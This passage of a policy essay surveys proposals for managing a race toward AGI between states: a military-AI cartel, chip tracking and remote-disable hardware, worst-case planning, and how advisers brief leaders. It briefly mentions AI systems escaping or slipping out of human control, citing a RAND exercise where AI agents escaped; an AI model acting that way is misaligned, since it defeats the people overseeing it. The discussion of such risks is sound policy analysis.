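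Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies to bring about something similar for AI. Members would put digital marks in military AI, run it on distinct hardware or isolated networks, and make its reasoning clear enough for auditors to follow. They would share military AI only with countries that accepted the same standards. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing customers. The American chemical industry accepted the treaty against chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year.

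A state could cheat by leaving off the digital mark that identifies a system as military, so the cartel would depend on its audits, which raise the problem of secrecy again. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel would fail if cheating brought a large or lasting advantage, or if the first state with AGI could eliminate its rivals. They assume that the great powers will reach AGI at about the same time and that everyone will see it happen. Their cartel could make the use of AI in weapons less alarming, but it would do little about a race for a decisive breakthrough.

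### Counting chips

Many proposals use computing power as a proxy for AI ability because software is hard to inspect, while the chips that run it are physical objects. Kreps wants governments to track computing power so that they misread each other less. The pause on superintelligence that Roussel and colleagues model would probably need some way to verify compliance.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe how the tracking could work, though they want it mainly to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. Sellers would need a licence that recorded each advanced chip and its buyer. Inspectors would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would confirm between visits that the chips were still there. Timing signals from known landmarks could locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, enough to show which country it is in. Chips could also be built to stop working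 unless they regularly received coded permission. They could be limited to connecting with an approved group of other chips, which would hinder anyone trying to assemble a secret supercomputer.

Patell and Guest point out that a worried rival needs to confirm both that the AI systems it knows about are not dangerous and that there are no others. Tracking chips helps with the second but does little for the first, since counting chips doesn't show what a model can do. Some of the hardware is also not ready, and they cite an estimate that the more flexible kinds of built-in control could need several more years of development. China might also refuse to depend on chips that an American authority could switch off.

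Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power behind a model and its scores on standard tests, and say the general pattern has held across fifteen orders of magnitude. Over that range, computing power easily distinguishes a leading project from a student's experiment. But a frightened government would want to know which of two leading projects is ahead, and computing power is much less useful for judging that.

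Chip tracking could do harm if better algorithms made large clusters unnecessary, because inspectors would keep reporting that a rival was honouring an agreement while it built AGI in a building nobody had thought to inspect. Katzke and Futerman expect that, for now, a superintelligence project would need data centres too large to hide.

### Planning for the worst

A government that cannot choose between these guesses might prepare for the most dangerous one. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, argue that American leaders often saw trouble coming but did not plan for its most difficult forms, citing the attacks of September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They want leaders to prepare now for AI crises that could arrive this decade, because measures that look unnecessary today may seem obvious afterwards. Despite the title, they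 do not predict the worst, and they ask for humility about which AI strategy is right.

The objection is that American precautions may set off a security dilemma. Chinese officials may mistake them for aggression, as Drexler warns about hedging in general, and prepare for the worst in turn. American officials will then take those preparations as proof that they were right to worry.

It is also unclear which worst case to plan for. China might reach superintelligence first, an American company might lose control of its own system, or a false alarm might start a war. Speeding up American AI, a natural response to the first danger, probably increases the other two.

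Some preparations alarm rivals much less than others. Backup systems for water and power would help after a Chinese cyberattack, an AI accident or a storm, and they threaten nobody. Stokes's plans for strikes on Chinese data centres would be useful in only one kind of crisis, and China would have good reason to fear them. Even a defensive measure, such as moving a data centre underground, can alarm a rival that relies on MAIM. Explaining the plan to the rival before construction began might reduce that alarm.

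### When the guess is wrong

The table shows how the main proposals would probably fare under different assumptions. "Early" means within a few years, and "late" means after a decade or more.

| Proposal | What states must know | Early AGI | Late AGI | Decisive advantage | Modest advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | How close a rival is to a breakthrough | No agreed rules for sabotage yet | Years of spying and false alarms | Could prevent a monopoly if spies notice in time | Risks war for little benefit |
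| AGI Rideout and Resilient Equilibrium | Which new threats to counter | Little time to build protection | Time to prepare, at a continuing cost | Protection may fail, leaving nuclear forces | Works well |
| Demonstrated restraint | Whether a promise will outlast a shift in power | Only weak signals are available | Better guarantees may exist, but leaders will change | Promises are hardest to believe | Small assurances may be enough |
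| AI cartel | Which systems are military | Standards arrive too late | Standards have time to take hold | Cheating is too tempting | Cheating gains little |
| Tracking chips | Where the chips are and what they do | Many chips lack the controls | Better algorithms may need fewer chips | One hidden project could be disastrous | Small violations matter less |

An early and decisive AGI is the hardest case for every proposal. MAIM is the only one designed mainly for a decisive advantage. It would also do the most damage if AGI gave no such advantage, because states acting on that mistake would carry out attacks. If governments made their AI industries resilient and AGI then turned out to be late and modest, they would mostly have wasted money. This is a reason to start with resilience, but not a conclusive one for someone who thinks a decisive advantage is likely and close.

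### What to tell leaders

All of these proposals depend on leaders taking AGI seriously before it arrives. A president who thinks superintelligence is science fiction will not pay to protect data centres from it or negotiate over inspections. But convincing leaders that AGI will be decisive also gives them a new reason to attack. Clark drew this dilemma from Burdette and Demelash's findings.

Aschenbrenner's essay *The Free World Must Prevail* says that whoever leads on superintelligence will have "a decisive military advantage" and that the United States must win. This warning might persuade a reader to protect American laboratories from spies, but if the reader learned that China was ahead, it might also persuade them that the United States had to stop China almost regardless of the consequences. Predd and colleagues similarly saw players who expected a first-mover advantage lean towards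 aggressive advice.

If officials overapplied Mueller's advice not to oversell AGI and said little about it, leaders would learn about it mainly from companies with a reason to exaggerate. Leaders might also learn about it too late, with only days to respond after a rival or a company announced success.

A warning that a rival's AGI may cause severe harm is much safer than one that says it will, because it gives leaders less reason to attack. In the earlier illustration, where an attack did 20 units of harm and worked half the time, a leader who expected 400 units of harm from a rival's AGI had a case for attacking once the rival's chance of success passed 10 percent. If advisers instead say that there is a 10 percent chance of such harm and a 90 percent chance of a loss of 20, the average harm falls to 58 and the threshold for attacking rises to 69 percent.

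Careful wording has limits, because some people think superintelligence could cause almost unlimited harm. If the worst case were 4,000 instead of 400, a 10 percent chance of it would bring the threshold back down to about 10 percent. The likely results of an attack would then matter more than the odds of a decisive AGI. If retaliation raised the losses from attacking to 400, no level of alarm in this example would justify an attack. Advisers who describe the danger of a rival's AGI should therefore explain, in the same briefing, how the rival might retaliate and whether copies of its model would survive.

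Covert sabotage is more worrying because the expected losses seem so small. With an average harm of 58 and expected losses of only 2, the threshold would fall from 69 percent to about 7 percent. A leader who would not bomb China for fear of nuclear war might still underestimate the risk of escalation from a secret cyberattack and approve one.

Advisers could try to avoid the dilemma by talking about the risk of losing control of AI instead of military advantage. Rivals share that danger, and the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted to work with China once they knew that AI agents had escaped. But fear of losing control does not always encourage cooperation. In MAIM, the fear that a rival will lose control of its AI is a reason to sabotage the rival's project, and in Tan's model, a state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has an extra reason to race.

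The order in which a government acts may do more to keep the peace than its choice of words. If it first builds backup systems, improves its ability to trace attacks and opens a channel to Beijing, its leaders will have options other than attacking when a warning comes later. These steps are easier to justify than an arms race because they are useful even if AGI never arrives. Someone must still persuade leaders that AGI deserves some money and attention, but that is a smaller claim than that AGI will decide who rules the world.
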